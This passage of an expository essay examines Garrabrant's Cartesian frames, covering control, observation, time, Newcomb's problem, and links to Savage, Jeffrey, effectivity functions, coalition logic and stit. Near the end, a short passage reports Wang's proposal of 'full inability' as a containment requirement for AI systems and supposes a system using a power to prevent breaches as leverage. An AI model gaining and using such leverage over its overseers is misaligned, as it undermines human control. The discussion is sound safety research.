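| Start, or after the first bit | 64 | 8 | first bit | both |
| After the first act, or after the second bit | 65,536 | 16 | first bit, first act, second bit | second |
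| End | 1 | 16 | all four | neither |

The frame changes when the agent acts but not when the agent sees a bit, because the agent's policy already specifies what to do for either value. An updateful agent would delete half the columns after seeing the first bit.

The frame in the middle row of the table has 16 different columns, although there are only eight combinations of first bit, first act and second bit. This is because externalizing moves the whole rule for the first act into the environment, including what the agent would have done if the first bit had been different. The later agent can respond to that unused half of the rule, even though no world includes it.

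A longer game gives a sequence of frames, in which each agent is a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Each frame represents the agent from a given moment onwards. To represent the agent during a single interval, Garrabrant uses the later agent's sister, the teammate that combines with it to form the earlier agent.

As time passes, the collection of sets an agent can control can only shrink, and the collection it can observe can only grow. The result for control holds because the earlier agent is a team that includes the later agent. If the later agent can ensure a set whatever its teammates do, the earlier agent can ensure it by making the same choice and picking anything for the teammates. The same argument works for preventing a set.

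For observation, suppose the agent observes S at the start, and take any two rows of the later agent. Each selects one row of the original frame from each block. Within a block, combine the two selected rows into a row that matches the first when the world is in S and the second when it is not. The combined row stays in the block because in each column its world matches that of one of the two selected rows, which agree up to time T. Doing this for every block gives the later agent the conditional policy it needs to observe S. A similar proof covers any two moments.

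Garrabrant describes time as a ritual in which an agent gives up control and gains the ability to condition its choices.

### Who supplies the clock

Garrabrant's original aim was to infer time from the matrix, but in this construction the modeller supplies the sequence of partitions. The theorem about control and observation can't reveal a mistake in that sequence, because it holds for any sequence in which each partition refines the one before. A modeller who put Yosef's third digit before Zoe's would still find control decreasing and observation increasing.

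Garrabrant says that he has covered only a small part of the topic of time, and that this approach is his favourite "at the moment". His alternative starts with pairs of partitions (U, V) for which the agent has a subagent that could choose U while observing V. He leaves open whether the subagent should be multiplicative.

In the two-round game, the whole agent can choose both acts while observing the first bit. The agent after the first act can choose only the second act, but it observes the first act and both bits. Each agent has a pair of partitions, one for what it can choose and one for what it observes. Garrabrant suggests looking at the pairs where neither partition could be made finer without making the other coarser, and thinks that this frontier "looks a lot like time". The idea is still a sketch, but it is closer to what he set out to find because the definition doesn't use a clock.

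One reader asked what "could choose U" should mean. An agent that can choose a partition should also be able to choose any coarser one, and it was not obvious that controllable sets behave this way. They do, except for the partition whose only piece is W, because no agent can prevent W.

Garrabrant returned to the subject of time in a separate framework called finite factored sets. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces it as a way to model how events depend on one another without assuming agency or belief.

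### Information sets without a tree

Economists had worked on the same inference decades earlier. In a game tree, an information set is a group of positions that the player to move can't tell apart. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, point out that trees with different information sets can have the same reduced normal form, the matrix left after merging equivalent strategies. This makes it hard to hold both that information sets matter and that the matrix contains everything that matters.

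They use a property called strategic independence, which the reduced matrix preserves, to define information sets for the matrix itself. They prove that these correspond closely to the information sets in trees. They can then apply ideas such as subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to make sense in every part of the tree, using only the matrix.

A sequel, *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994), explains that the new information sets capture situations in which a player can make certain decisions as if they knew that the opponents' strategies came from a particular subset. In a frame, the opponents' strategies are columns, so the player needs rows that allow separate choices for columns inside and outside the subset. Garrabrant's test for observability requires nearly the same thing.

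The main difference is that the economists' idea applies to certain decisions, while Garrabrant's test covers the whole policy. In the four rows where Yosef's first digit is 0, Zoe's digit is 0 in the columns "picks 0" and "copies", and 1 in the other two. For any two of these rows, one of the four matches the first in one pair of columns and the second in the other pair. Yosef can therefore choose his third digit as if he knew which pair Zoe's strategy came from. This fails across all eight rows because he can't make his first digit depend on hers. The information that Garrabrant gets by externalizing can thus be found by looking at part of the table, without a clock.

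The two approaches also describe information differently, since Garrabrant's observables are sets of worlds and the economists use sets of strategies. The set of strategies "picks 0" and "copies" corresponds to a fact about Zoe's digit only when Yosef's first digit is 0, because the two strategies give different digits when it is 1.

Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson also reconstruct a tree from the matrix. They look for a tree in which, whenever the matrix lets a player decide as if they knew something, the player actually knows it at that point. Their algorithm builds such a tree whenever one exists, and they give a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist. If a matrix fails the condition, no single order of events accounts for every opportunity to respond.

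## Judging whether a frame fits

Every frame so far has relied on judgments the theory leaves to the modeller, such as which options are real and which columns to include. Newcomb's problem shows how much can depend on these judgments.

### Newcomb's problem in two frames

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. In what Spencer and Wells call the classic version (*Why Take Both Boxes?*), she knows that the predictor is "uncannily good".

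Garrabrant and colleagues use the problem to introduce decision matrices, with one column for each state of the opaque box. In the worlds below, 1 or 2 is the number of boxes she takes, and f or e means that the opaque box is full or empty:

| | full | empty |
|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1f ($1,000,000) | 1e ($0) |
| **take both** | 2f ($1,001,000) | 2e ($1,000) |

The set {1f, 2f} means "the opaque box is full". Each row has one world in this set and one outside it, so the agent can neither ensure nor prevent it. This frame has the same structure as the blind umbrella frame, with the money in place of the weather. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either column.

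Now suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. The worlds 1e and 2f can't happen, but a frame must have a world in every cell. The two impossible cells share neither a row nor a column, so deleting rows or columns to remove both leaves at most one cell, and the agent then has no choice to make.

The other approach is to use a column that describes how the predictor responds to her:

| | predicts correctly |
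|---|---|
| **take one** | 1f ($1,000,000) |
| **take both** | 2e ($1,000) |

Here the first row lies inside {1f, 2f} and the second lies outside it, so she controls whether the box is full, and taking one box earns her $999,000 more than taking both.

An earlier check on columns was whether a column's label would still be true if the agent switched rows. That check doesn't settle the disagreement here, because the two sides differ on whether a full box would still be full if she took both. Two-boxers say it would, because the predictor has finished and nothing she does now can move the money. A one-boxer who accepts the second frame says it wouldn't, because a predictor who is never wrong would have foreseen the switch.

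Both frames are parts of a larger one, with a column for every way the contents of the box could depend on her choice:

| | full regardless | empty regardless | right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1f | 1e | 1f | 1e |
| **take both** | 2f | 2e | 2e | 2f |

Keeping the first two columns gives the two-boxer's frame, and keeping only the third gives the one-boxer's. People who disagree about how many boxes to take are therefore disagreeing about which columns to keep, and no theorem about frames determines which columns are right.

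Agreeing on the first frame wouldn't end the argument either. The standard case for two-boxing uses a causal dominance principle, roughly that one option is better than another if it does better whatever the state of things outside the agent's influence. Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to this principle. They still recommend taking both boxes, but they argue from a link between rational choice, guidance and getting the most actual value.

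The best defense of the framework comes from *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022). Garrabrant thinks the main problem of decision theory is working out how the world depends on one's actions. Dividing the world into agent and environment does this, since each environment option is a function from the agent's choice to a world. The division therefore supplies all the counterfactuals, the facts about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. If he is right, Newcomb's problem is a question about frames. This diagnosis is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two tables.

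The same post sketches a looser kind of frame that could leave some cells out. In an ordinary frame, every agent option combines with every environment option. In a "thick" frame, the agent and environment share a boundary and have to agree about it. Garrabrant pictures the world as a continuous function over some region, which could be the temperature at each point of a room. If the agent occupies part of the room, its temperatures and the environment's must match where the two parts meet. The pairs that can occur are

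$$\bigcup_{b \in B} A_b \times E_b$$

where B is the set of boundary states, and A_b and E_b are the agent and environment options that fit boundary state b. Once b is fixed, everything that fits it can combine freely.

For a perfect predictor, the boundary could be the prediction. If the prediction is "one box", the only pair is taking one box and finding it full (1f). If it is "both", the only pair is taking both and finding the opaque box empty (2e). The union contains only 1f and 2e, as required. But each prediction leaves the agent only one option, which is hard to describe as a choice. Garrabrant presents thick frames informally and doesn't define control or observation for them.

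### The free-choice assumption

All the Newcomb tables assume that the agent could take either one box or both. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this assumption to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that an agent has the power to make true if he pleases. The definition does not include a way to tell what an agent has the power to do.

Deterministic agents make this difficult even without a predictor. Suppose a computer program decides whether to take an umbrella, and its code guarantees that it will. A modeller who lists only what the program will do gets a single row, u. By the earlier definitions, the program then controls nothing and observes everything. A modeller who ignores the code gets two rows, u and n, and the program then controls whether it has an umbrella. The second modeller finds more control in the same program only by using less information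 about it.

The Alignment Newsletter avoids this difficulty by making the theory conditional. If someone already models part of the world as able to make choices, a frame is an appropriate way to describe that part's perspective. This is reasonable, and people do treat deterministic things as choosers, as when a chess player considers what a program could play next. But the condition doesn't determine which options belong in the table.

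In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Garrabrant said he had finished Cartesian frames unsatisfied, because the function from A × E to W seemed to come from something more basic and the theory didn't treat it that way. He wanted to start with a bare relation between pairs and worlds, and to treat "every pair has a world" as a condition the relation might meet. He also wanted to explain why A × E is a product, a structure that lets a modeller imagine changing A and E independently.

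In the perfect predictor example, a frame whose columns are "full" and "empty" fails the first condition, because two of the four row and column pairs don't correspond to any possible world. Garrabrant's dissatisfaction with Cartesian frames led him to develop finite factored sets.

### The atmosphere as an agent

Rohin Shah's example of the atmosphere raises a different problem, because here the matrix is easy to fill in and the "agent" is implausible:

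| | ice melts | ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | Hot | Neutral |
| **don't trap it** | Neutral | Cool |

The atmosphere can ensure {Hot, Neutral} by trapping sunlight and prevent {Hot} by not trapping it. It controls nothing, because both rows contain Neutral.

This lack of control doesn't rule the atmosphere out as an agent, because it disappears when the worlds are described in more detail. The Alignment Newsletter also gives a more detailed set of worlds, YY, YN, NY and NN, where the first letter records whether the atmosphere traps sunlight and the second whether the ice melts. The rows are then {YY, YN} and {NY, NN}. They have no world in common, so the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight.

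The detailed frame, like the blind umbrella frame, has a different world in each of its four cells, so the two tables differ only in the names of the worlds. Any test for agency that used only the pattern of worlds would therefore give the same result for the atmosphere and for a person with an umbrella.

Defenders of the framework can say that it was never meant to detect agents. In the discussion of *Boundaries vs Frames*, one commenter distinguished finding a language for making progress on agency in general from finding a condition that a system must meet to contain an agent, and placed Cartesian frames in the first project. Another agreed, and added that the general language should be able to describe a system in thermal equilibrium, where nothing is changing on a large scale, but that a theory of agents shouldn't apply to it.

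Garrabrant took a similar view on the AXRP podcast when discussing his later framework. When the interviewer suggested restricting what counts as an agent, he answered that part of his aim was to avoid having to make that choice. His favourite informal definition is that agency is a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's modelling and optimising. For example, someone drives to the shop because they are going to eat later. The atmosphere would presumably fail this test, but the test can't be applied to a frame's matrix, which doesn't record modelling or optimising.

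Shah accepts this limit and warns readers not to expect a result that would let them find agents by looking at a neural network. He still views the framework favourably. He writes that AI safety researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent but had lacked a nice formalisation. He particularly likes being able to compare different lines and to make "subagent" precise. He also credits Garrabrant with real progress on the idea that observing something means being able to base decisions on it, and says it was new to him that the environment must have all the control over whatever the agent observes.

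Shah judges foundational theories by whether someone can explain the main results without difficult notation, and he thinks Cartesian frames do very well on this test. He skipped most of the proofs and could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. However, he left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive. This is good evidence that the ideas are clear but weaker evidence that they are useful, since a theory can be easy to explain without helping anyone solve a problem they already had.

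### How one column can remove control

In the one-boxer's frame, the agent has complete control over whether the box is full. Suppose the predictor is slightly less reliable and occasionally fills the box whatever she is going to do. The frame needs a second column:

| | right | full regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1f | 1f |
| **take both** | 2e | 2f |

The agent can still ensure that the box is full, but she can no longer prevent it, so she doesn't control whether it is full. The table is the same whether the predictor errs once in a million times or half the time, so the frame can't express the view that a nearly perfect predictor should be treated much like a perfect one.

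Observation is just as fragile, and the Alignment Newsletter calls the test for it "very black-or-white". The person in the earlier example has three coats and sees which of four kinds of weather it is, and so has 81 policies. If the worlds record both coat and weather, deleting any one of the 81 rows leaves the person unable to observe anything about the weather, because some pair of the remaining rows would combine to make the deleted one, whichever kinds of weather the test concerns.

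The usual reply is that a modeller can exclude the problematic column by assumption. This works well for the meteor. The full table already shows that, unless there is a meteor, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, since it can guarantee having one and can also guarantee not having one.

The exception clause sets aside exactly the meteor column, because m appears nowhere else. In the four-column Newcomb frame, each world appears in two columns, so no set of worlds singles out one column. For example, the prediction is right in the worlds {1f, 2e}, but 1f also appears under "full regardless" and 2e under "empty regardless". The modeller therefore has to delete a column to set it aside, and can support almost any claim about control by choosing which columns to delete. Keeping only "right" or only "wrong" gives the agent control over the box, but she fills it by taking one box in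 the first case and both in the second.

A claim that an agent controls something is only as strong as the reasons for leaving columns out of the frame. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can safely ignore meteors, but a company that insures cities may not be able to. A frame cannot record how unlikely a deleted column was.

### Adding probabilities and utilities

The obvious remedy is to give the columns probabilities. The snack example, with numbers for how much the agent likes each result, shows what happens when duplicate columns merge. Suppose the probabilities are:

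| | oranges (0.1) | apples (0.2) | oranges, chocolate (0.3) | apples, chocolate (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Merging gives "fruit only" a probability of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and "fruit and chocolate" a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Asking for chocolate is worth 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.7 on average, the same as in the larger table, and not asking is worth 2 in both. Merging duplicate columns never changes an option's average, because the columns give the same result for every option and only their total probability affects the average.

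But the merged table is worse for learning, because columns that are duplicates for the current choice can still differ in what they imply about later evidence. Suppose the agent hears that there are no apples. In the larger table, the probability of chocolate rises from 0.7 to 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. The agent can't make this update with the merged table because it no longer has separate columns for apples and oranges.

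The equivalence relation would also need to change. Two frames with the same collapsed matrix count as equivalent, even if chocolate has probability 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other. An agent who had to pay to ask might ask in the first frame and not in the second.

Combining frames is harder still, because the probabilities in the original frames may not determine those in the combined one. Alice's prisoner's dilemma, for example, has one frame in which she is committed to cooperating and another in which she is committed to defecting. Their sum has four columns: Bob cooperates, Bob defects, Bob copies Alice, and Bob does the opposite. If Bob cooperates with probability ½ in each original frame, the columns could have weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0, which means Bob ignores Alice, or 0, 0, ½ and ½, which means he always reacts to her. The modeller needs more information to choose between them.

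Garrabrant and colleagues leave for future work the question of how a probability measure over environments interacts with the rest of the framework. They say that understanding this would let them express claims such as "this agent maximises expected utility". They expect utility to be more straightforward and point to the snack example, where the worlds are already levels of enjoyment.

Some hoped-for applications of Cartesian frames depend on additions to the frame, such as preferences and probabilities. One involves the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. To judge whether a group chooses rationally, a modeller needs its preferences and, in most cases, its probabilities.

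Even with both, Newcomb's problem stays open. In the full-or-empty frame, any fixed probability of a full box makes taking both worth $1,000 more. If the columns are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, then

$$\text{take one: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{take both: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The two frames contain the same four worlds, with the same values. They differ in which facts stay fixed when the agent chooses differently, and the modeller has to decide which facts those are before assigning any probabilities.

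Garrabrant may not fill this gap. He said on the AXRP podcast that he didn't plan to work much with probability and was looking for the part of the theory of independence that doesn't require it.

### Unlimited thinking

A frame also puts no limit on how much its agent can compute. Suppose a safe has ten possible codes, and a note beside it gives the right one in a cipher that the person in the room can't break. Each code produces a different note. The person can read the note and then enter any code, so the frame has ten columns and 10¹⁰ rows, one for every way of choosing a code for each note. In one of those rows, the person enters the right code every time. According to the frame, the person can therefore guarantee that the safe opens.

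The modeller could delete that row because the person has no way of finding it. But if the worlds record the note and the code entered, the person in the frame then no longer observes anything about the note, which is the same problem that deleting one of the 81 coat policies causes. The frame describes a codebreaker if the row stays and someone who can't read if it is deleted, and neither fits the real person, who can read the note but can't decode it.

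The worlds in a frame can record the resources an agent uses to think, as in Garrabrant's example of the hot AI that tests for primes. This helps when a calculation takes a lot of resources, but not when the agent can't do it at all.

The theory also lacks an account of self-knowledge, for a similar reason. A world can include an agent's thoughts, such as a belief that it has three options, but nothing in the theory connects this belief to the number of rows in the agent's frame. An outsider could write a frame for Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's story, but the theory doesn't explain how she could write one herself.

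### Where the worlds come from

Garrabrant wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world. He starts with a set of worlds defined before any agent is, which raises the question of how neutral that starting point is.

One reader of Garrabrant's posts argued that the elements of W, the set of possible worlds, can't be complete microscopic states of the universe. Microscopic physics doesn't merge different states into one, so each pairing of an agent's option with an environment's option would lead to a different world, and the matrix would only record the two choices. If every cell is different, no row can match one row in some columns and a different row in the rest, so an agent with at least two options can observe only what is true in every cell or in none. An interesting W therefore has to omit some details, and someone has to choose which ones.

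The same reader asked why keeping W fixed was useful if W was already an abstraction designed for one agent, and guessed that it was for comparing agents with their subagents. Garrabrant confirmed the guess. On this view, W only needs to be shared by the frames a modeller wants to compare.

The set of worlds also doesn't determine which frame is natural. On the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant gave the example of a number that is 0 or 1 and also green or blue. He defined "grue" to mean a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and colour together identify each of the four possibilities exactly, and so do number and grueness.

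Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The prediction is right if the agent takes only the opaque box and it is full, or takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. "The prediction is right" therefore relates to "the opaque box is full" as grue relates to green. The four possible worlds (one box or two, full or empty) give no reason to prefer either description. In later work, Garrabrant looks for grounds to prefer colour to grueness, but a Cartesian frame takes the description as given.

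*Boundaries vs Frames* defends starting with states of the world instead of physical objects. A biologist can specify an organism by listing its atoms, and each such list gives a frame that separates the state of those atoms from the state of everything else. A gene, an idea or an algorithm has no fixed list of atoms, but a modeller may still want to separate it from its surroundings. Frames can represent this kind of separation too, and separations between physical objects are a special case.

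Garrabrant also says in that post that he had hoped to find one true way of dividing the world into independent parts, but no longer expects it to be that simple. He thinks a modeller may need several frames at once, with no deeper division that includes them all. This makes the variety of frames over a single W seem more like an advantage than a temporary workaround.

The framework therefore partly meets its aim. It has no permanent boundary between agent and environment, its worlds can include an agent's thoughts and even its non-existence, and it allows one agent to be part of another. But within each frame, the agent and environment are as separate as they are in Hutter's model.

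### Favourable assessments

The warmest published assessment is in *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, a December 2021 post defending posts from 2020 that Pace thought other LessWrong readers had underrated. He gave *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* a +9, when most of his picks got a +4. He admitted that he didn't understand the idea the first few times he read the mathematics, and that it made sense only after he saw some examples and thought about them.

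Pace valued Cartesian frames for giving him a new perspective on his own life. He wrote that he has more agency the more he treats a constraint as something he could fight to change, and that he has no agency over a fact he can't imagine being false. The second claim fits the theory, because an agent can't control a set that contains every world in its matrix. The first is riskier, because adding a row for "overcome the constraint" gives the agent more power on paper, but whether that row belongs there is an empirical question.

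The wider hope is that research of this kind will help in building AI systems that do what people want. Pace called this "a pipe-dream at the minute", though he was glad to support it.

By late 2022, Garrabrant was more interested in developing finite factored sets than Cartesian frames. When Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries had prompted *Boundaries vs Frames*, suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", Garrabrant liked the word but saw little benefit in the change.

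His own standard for a framework is fairly forgiving. He told AXRP that he often works with ideas he knows are wrong in many ways, and keeps using them as long as they lead to good ideas.

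## Comparison with decision theory, game theory and Chu spaces

Most of the mathematics of Cartesian frames existed before the term did. Decision theorists and game theorists both use tables with options on one axis and circumstances on the other, and mathematicians study such tables in general under the name Chu spaces. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says that his posts on sums, products and equivalence mostly cover standard facts about Chu spaces.

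### Savage's acts

In Savage's decision theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Each row a of a frame is also a function, which assigns the world a · e to each column e. Two rows are duplicates exactly when they are the same function, so if we merge duplicate rows, a frame is a set of Savage's acts, with columns as the states and worlds as the consequences.

Savage's theory covers every function from states to consequences, whereas a frame can contain any selection of them. With two states and two consequences, Savage has 2² = 4 acts:

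| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **always** | umbrella | umbrella |
| **never** | no umbrella | no umbrella |
| **match the rain** | umbrella | no umbrella |
| **match the sun** | no umbrella | umbrella |

If each cell also records the weather, this is the umbrella frame with the window. The blind frame has only the first two rows.

If the cells leave out the weather, the same four rows describe an agent that observes nothing of interest. Each column then contains both "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and an observable set must include either all of a column's outcomes or none of them. Savage's consequences often leave out the state, so a modeller who wants to ask Garrabrant's question about observation has to add the state to them.

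Savage needs the full set of acts because he derives a person's probabilities and values from their preferences among acts. The drawback is that some of these acts are impossible, such as one that leaves a person soaked by rain on a sunny day. A frame contains only the acts the modeller thinks are available, but preferences among so few acts may not determine any probabilities.

### Jeffrey's acts

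For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. A proposition corresponds to a set of worlds, so it is natural to call a set S an act if the agent can ensure S. In the blind frame, "the agent has an umbrella" then counts as an act and "it rains" does not. This definition is slightly too broad, because it also includes W, the set of all worlds, which holds whatever the agent does.

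A row contains more information than a proposition. In the frame for calling a coin toss, the rows for "call heads" and "call tails" each contain one win and one loss, so both correspond to the proposition {win, lose}. To tell them apart, Jeffrey would need worlds that record the call.

He also has no use for columns. If there are finitely many worlds, he values an act S by averaging over the worlds in it:

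$$V(S) = \sum_{w \in S} P(w \mid S)\, V(w)$$

Here P(w | S) is the probability of w given S, and V(w) is the value of w. The formula can be applied to Newcomb's problem without deciding which columns belong in the table. But the agent needs probabilities for its own acts, and the formula gives 0/0 for an act with probability zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. A frame avoids the 0/0 because it has no probabilities for its rows, but it also provides no way to value them.

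### Game forms

A game form is a game without the players' preferences, a distinction that *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) makes explicitly. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, give the example of two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
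|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | s1 | s2 |
| **Stravinsky** | s2 | s3 |

The two players meet in s1 and s3 and miss each other in s2. To turn this into a game, we give the first player a payoff of 2 and the second a payoff of 1 in s1, the reverse in s3, and both players 0 in s2.

Without its payoffs, the table of a two-player game is called a game form, and it is a Cartesian frame with the first player as the agent. Conversely, every frame with at least one row and one column is a two-player game form. Game theorists require each player to have at least one strategy, which excludes Garrabrant's frames 0, ⊤ and null.

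His use of policies as rows is also standard. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* represents the strategies of a player who moves after seeing the first player's choice as functions from that choice to a reply. The four policies of the person at the window are functions of this kind, with the weather as the first player.

Game theorists also merge duplicate strategies, using the reduced normal form of a game, in which two strategies count as one if they give every player the same payoffs against everything the others might do. If each world is a list of the players' payoffs, the biextensional collapse of a two-player game is this reduced form. If the worlds include more than payoffs, the collapse may merge fewer strategies. For example, two roads that always give everyone the same payoffs count as one strategy in the reduced form, but they are separate rows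 if the worlds include which road was taken.

A stronger version of the reduced form also removes a strategy if a random mixture of others gives the same average payoffs. Suppose these numbers are what the column player pays the row player:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 2 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b earns 1 on average in either column, so the stronger reduction removes c. The biextensional collapse keeps all three rows because no two are identical.

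### What players can force

An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied these functions in 1982. A group C can force the set X if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever the other players do:

$$X \in E(C) \iff \text{there is } \sigma_C \text{ such that for every } \sigma_{\overline{C}}, \; o(\sigma_C, \sigma_{\overline{C}}) \in X$$

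Here σ_C is a joint strategy for the group, the σ with a bar is one for everyone else, and o gives the outcome. For one player against another, this is Garrabrant's definition of ensurability. In the concert example, all four groups match a frame:

| Group | Sets it can force | Frame with the same ensurable sets |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | {s1, s2, s3} | the bystander's frame, 1 |
| first player | {s1, s2}, {s2, s3}, {s1, s2, s3} | the concert frame |
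| second player | {s1, s2}, {s2, s3}, {s1, s2, s3} | its dual |
| both players | every non-empty set | the tensor of the concert frame and its dual |

The last match is not guaranteed. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the worlds record only whether the coins match. The players can obviously produce a match if they cooperate. But the tensor of their frames has two columns:

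| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **both heads** | match | mismatch |
| **heads, tails** | mismatch | match |
| **tails, heads** | mismatch | match |
| **both tails** | match | mismatch |

The second column is spurious. It comes from the morphism that swaps heads and tails for both players, and it prevents the team from guaranteeing a match. An effectivity function avoids this because it starts from a game form that specifies all the players. The frames give the right answer if the worlds record both coins.

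*Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) also defines a weaker kind of power, β-effectivity, in which a group may choose its strategy after learning what everyone else has chosen. In a frame, the agent has this power over S if every column contains a world in S. The blind agent has it over {ur, ns}, "the umbrella matches the rain", but only the person at the window can ensure that set.

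An effectivity function contains less information than a frame. For example, if the only worlds are "win" and "lose", calling a coin toss and guessing which of three cups hides a ball have the same effectivity functions, because in both games neither side can force a win or a loss alone, and the two together can force either. But their frames aren't equivalent, because one table is two by two, the other is three by three, and neither has duplicate rows or columns. As Vannucci describes it, an effectivity function specifies who can do what, a strategic game form adds how, and a game tree adds when.

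### Coalition logic

Marc Pauly built a logic on effectivity functions, in which the formula [C]φ means that the group C can force φ to be true. His representation theorem was meant to identify exactly the effectivity functions that come from game forms. Its conditions require, for example, that if a group can force X, it can also force any set containing X, and that if one group can force X and another with no members in common can force Y, the two together can force "X and Y". *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2010) characterises the functions by these two properties, monotonicity and superadditivity.

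Goranko and colleagues found that Pauly's theorem fails for some games with infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, a single player can force any infinite set of natural numbers but no finite set. This meets Pauly's conditions, but no game form fits it, because each strategy in a one-player game leads to one number, so the player could force a set with one member. They repair the theorem by adding a condition. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) notes that this condition always holds when there are finitely many outcomes.

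A single agent's ensurable sets have far fewer constraints. Any collection of non-empty sets of worlds can be the ensurable sets of some frame, provided it includes W and every superset of its members. One such frame is the sum of the bystander frames 1_S, one for each S in the collection. In this frame, the agent chooses a set S and the environment chooses a world from it.

Coalition logic also has a close relative of controllability. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sorts a group's power over a proposition into four categories, which all occur in the blind umbrella frame:

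| Wang's category | Can ensure it | Can prevent it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| full control | yes | yes | has an umbrella |
| positive determination | yes | no | has an umbrella or it rains |
| adverse determination | no | yes | has an umbrella and it rains |
| full inability | no | no | it rains |

Full control is the same as Garrabrant's controllability. Wang proves that if a group has full control over a proposition, everyone outside the group has full inability over it. The converse fails in matching pennies, where each player alone can neither force nor prevent a match.

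Adding worlds to a controllable set can make it uncontrollable, but Wang also shows that any set between two controllable sets is controllable. Suppose S is inside T, T is inside U, and the agent controls S and U. Any row that ensures S also ensures T, and any row that prevents U also prevents T. The other three categories have the same property.

Wang suggests using full inability as a requirement for containing AI systems. The requirement rules out both the power to cause a security breach and the power to guarantee that none happens, because a system with only the second power might use it as leverage. However, the requirement is weak in another respect, because a system that could cause a breach in all but one very unlikely circumstance would still count as unable to force one.

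### Seeing to it that

Philosophers have a separate logic of what agents bring about, usually called stit. Nuel Belnap and his collaborators created it, and John Horty's 2001 book is an important later work. It is built around sentences of the form "a sees to it that Q", the example in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) explains the basic model. Time is a tree of moments, and a history is one complete branch. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through it into non-overlapping cells. An agent sees to it that φ in a given history if φ is true at that moment in every history in the same cell. A stricter version, called deliberative stit, also requires φ to be false at that moment in some history passing through it.

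The blind umbrella frame translates directly if each world is a history:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **cell u** | ur | us |
| **cell n** | nr | ns |

In the history ur, the agent sees to it that it has an umbrella, because it has one in every history in cell u. The agent doesn't see to it that it rains. The agent can ensure S exactly when it sees to it that S in some history. Stit can therefore express both what an agent does in a particular history and what it could do, while a frame expresses only what it could do.

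Deliberative stit is still weaker than control. In ur, the agent deliberately sees to it that it has an umbrella or it rains, since this is true throughout row u and false in ns. But the agent can't prevent that proposition, as control requires, because row n contains nr.

The frame with the window doesn't translate in the same way, because its rows u and u ↔ r both contain ur and the cells of a stit model can't overlap. A stit model would place the choice at a later moment, once it is raining, when the agent chooses between the remaining histories ur and nr. The stit modeller therefore has to specify when the agent chooses.

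Stit also requires each agent's choices to be compatible with every combination of choices by the others, just as a frame has a world in every cell. *Connecting Logics of Choice and Change* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2012) shows that if every combination of choices leaves exactly one history, the model becomes a matrix. If several histories remain, the modeller can add agents, perhaps including "the environment", to account for the differences. A frame with a different world in every cell is thus a stit model of one moment, with the environment as the second agent.

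In *Action Theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) classify stit among the theories that identify an action with its result and leave out the means. Cartesian frames do the same when duplicate rows merge. This suits actions such as opening a door, but van Benthem and Pacuit point out that dancing a tango involves much more than ending up having danced one. A modeller who cares about the steps could include them in the worlds, or use dynamic logic, which has names for actions.

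### Arrow's theorem and group rationality

Suppose three friends rank cake, pie and fruit. One prefers cake to pie to fruit, another pie to fruit to cake, and the third fruit to cake to pie. Two of the three prefer cake to pie, two prefer pie to fruit, and two prefer fruit to cake, so majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking.

Arrow's theorem extends this to other voting rules. With at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, one member is a dictator under any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two alternatives using only how the members rank those two.

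Garrabrant and colleagues argue that combining frames differs from Arrow's setting in two ways. It combines actions rather than preferences, and the group can have different options from its members, whereas in Arrow's setting the individuals and the group all rank the same alternatives.

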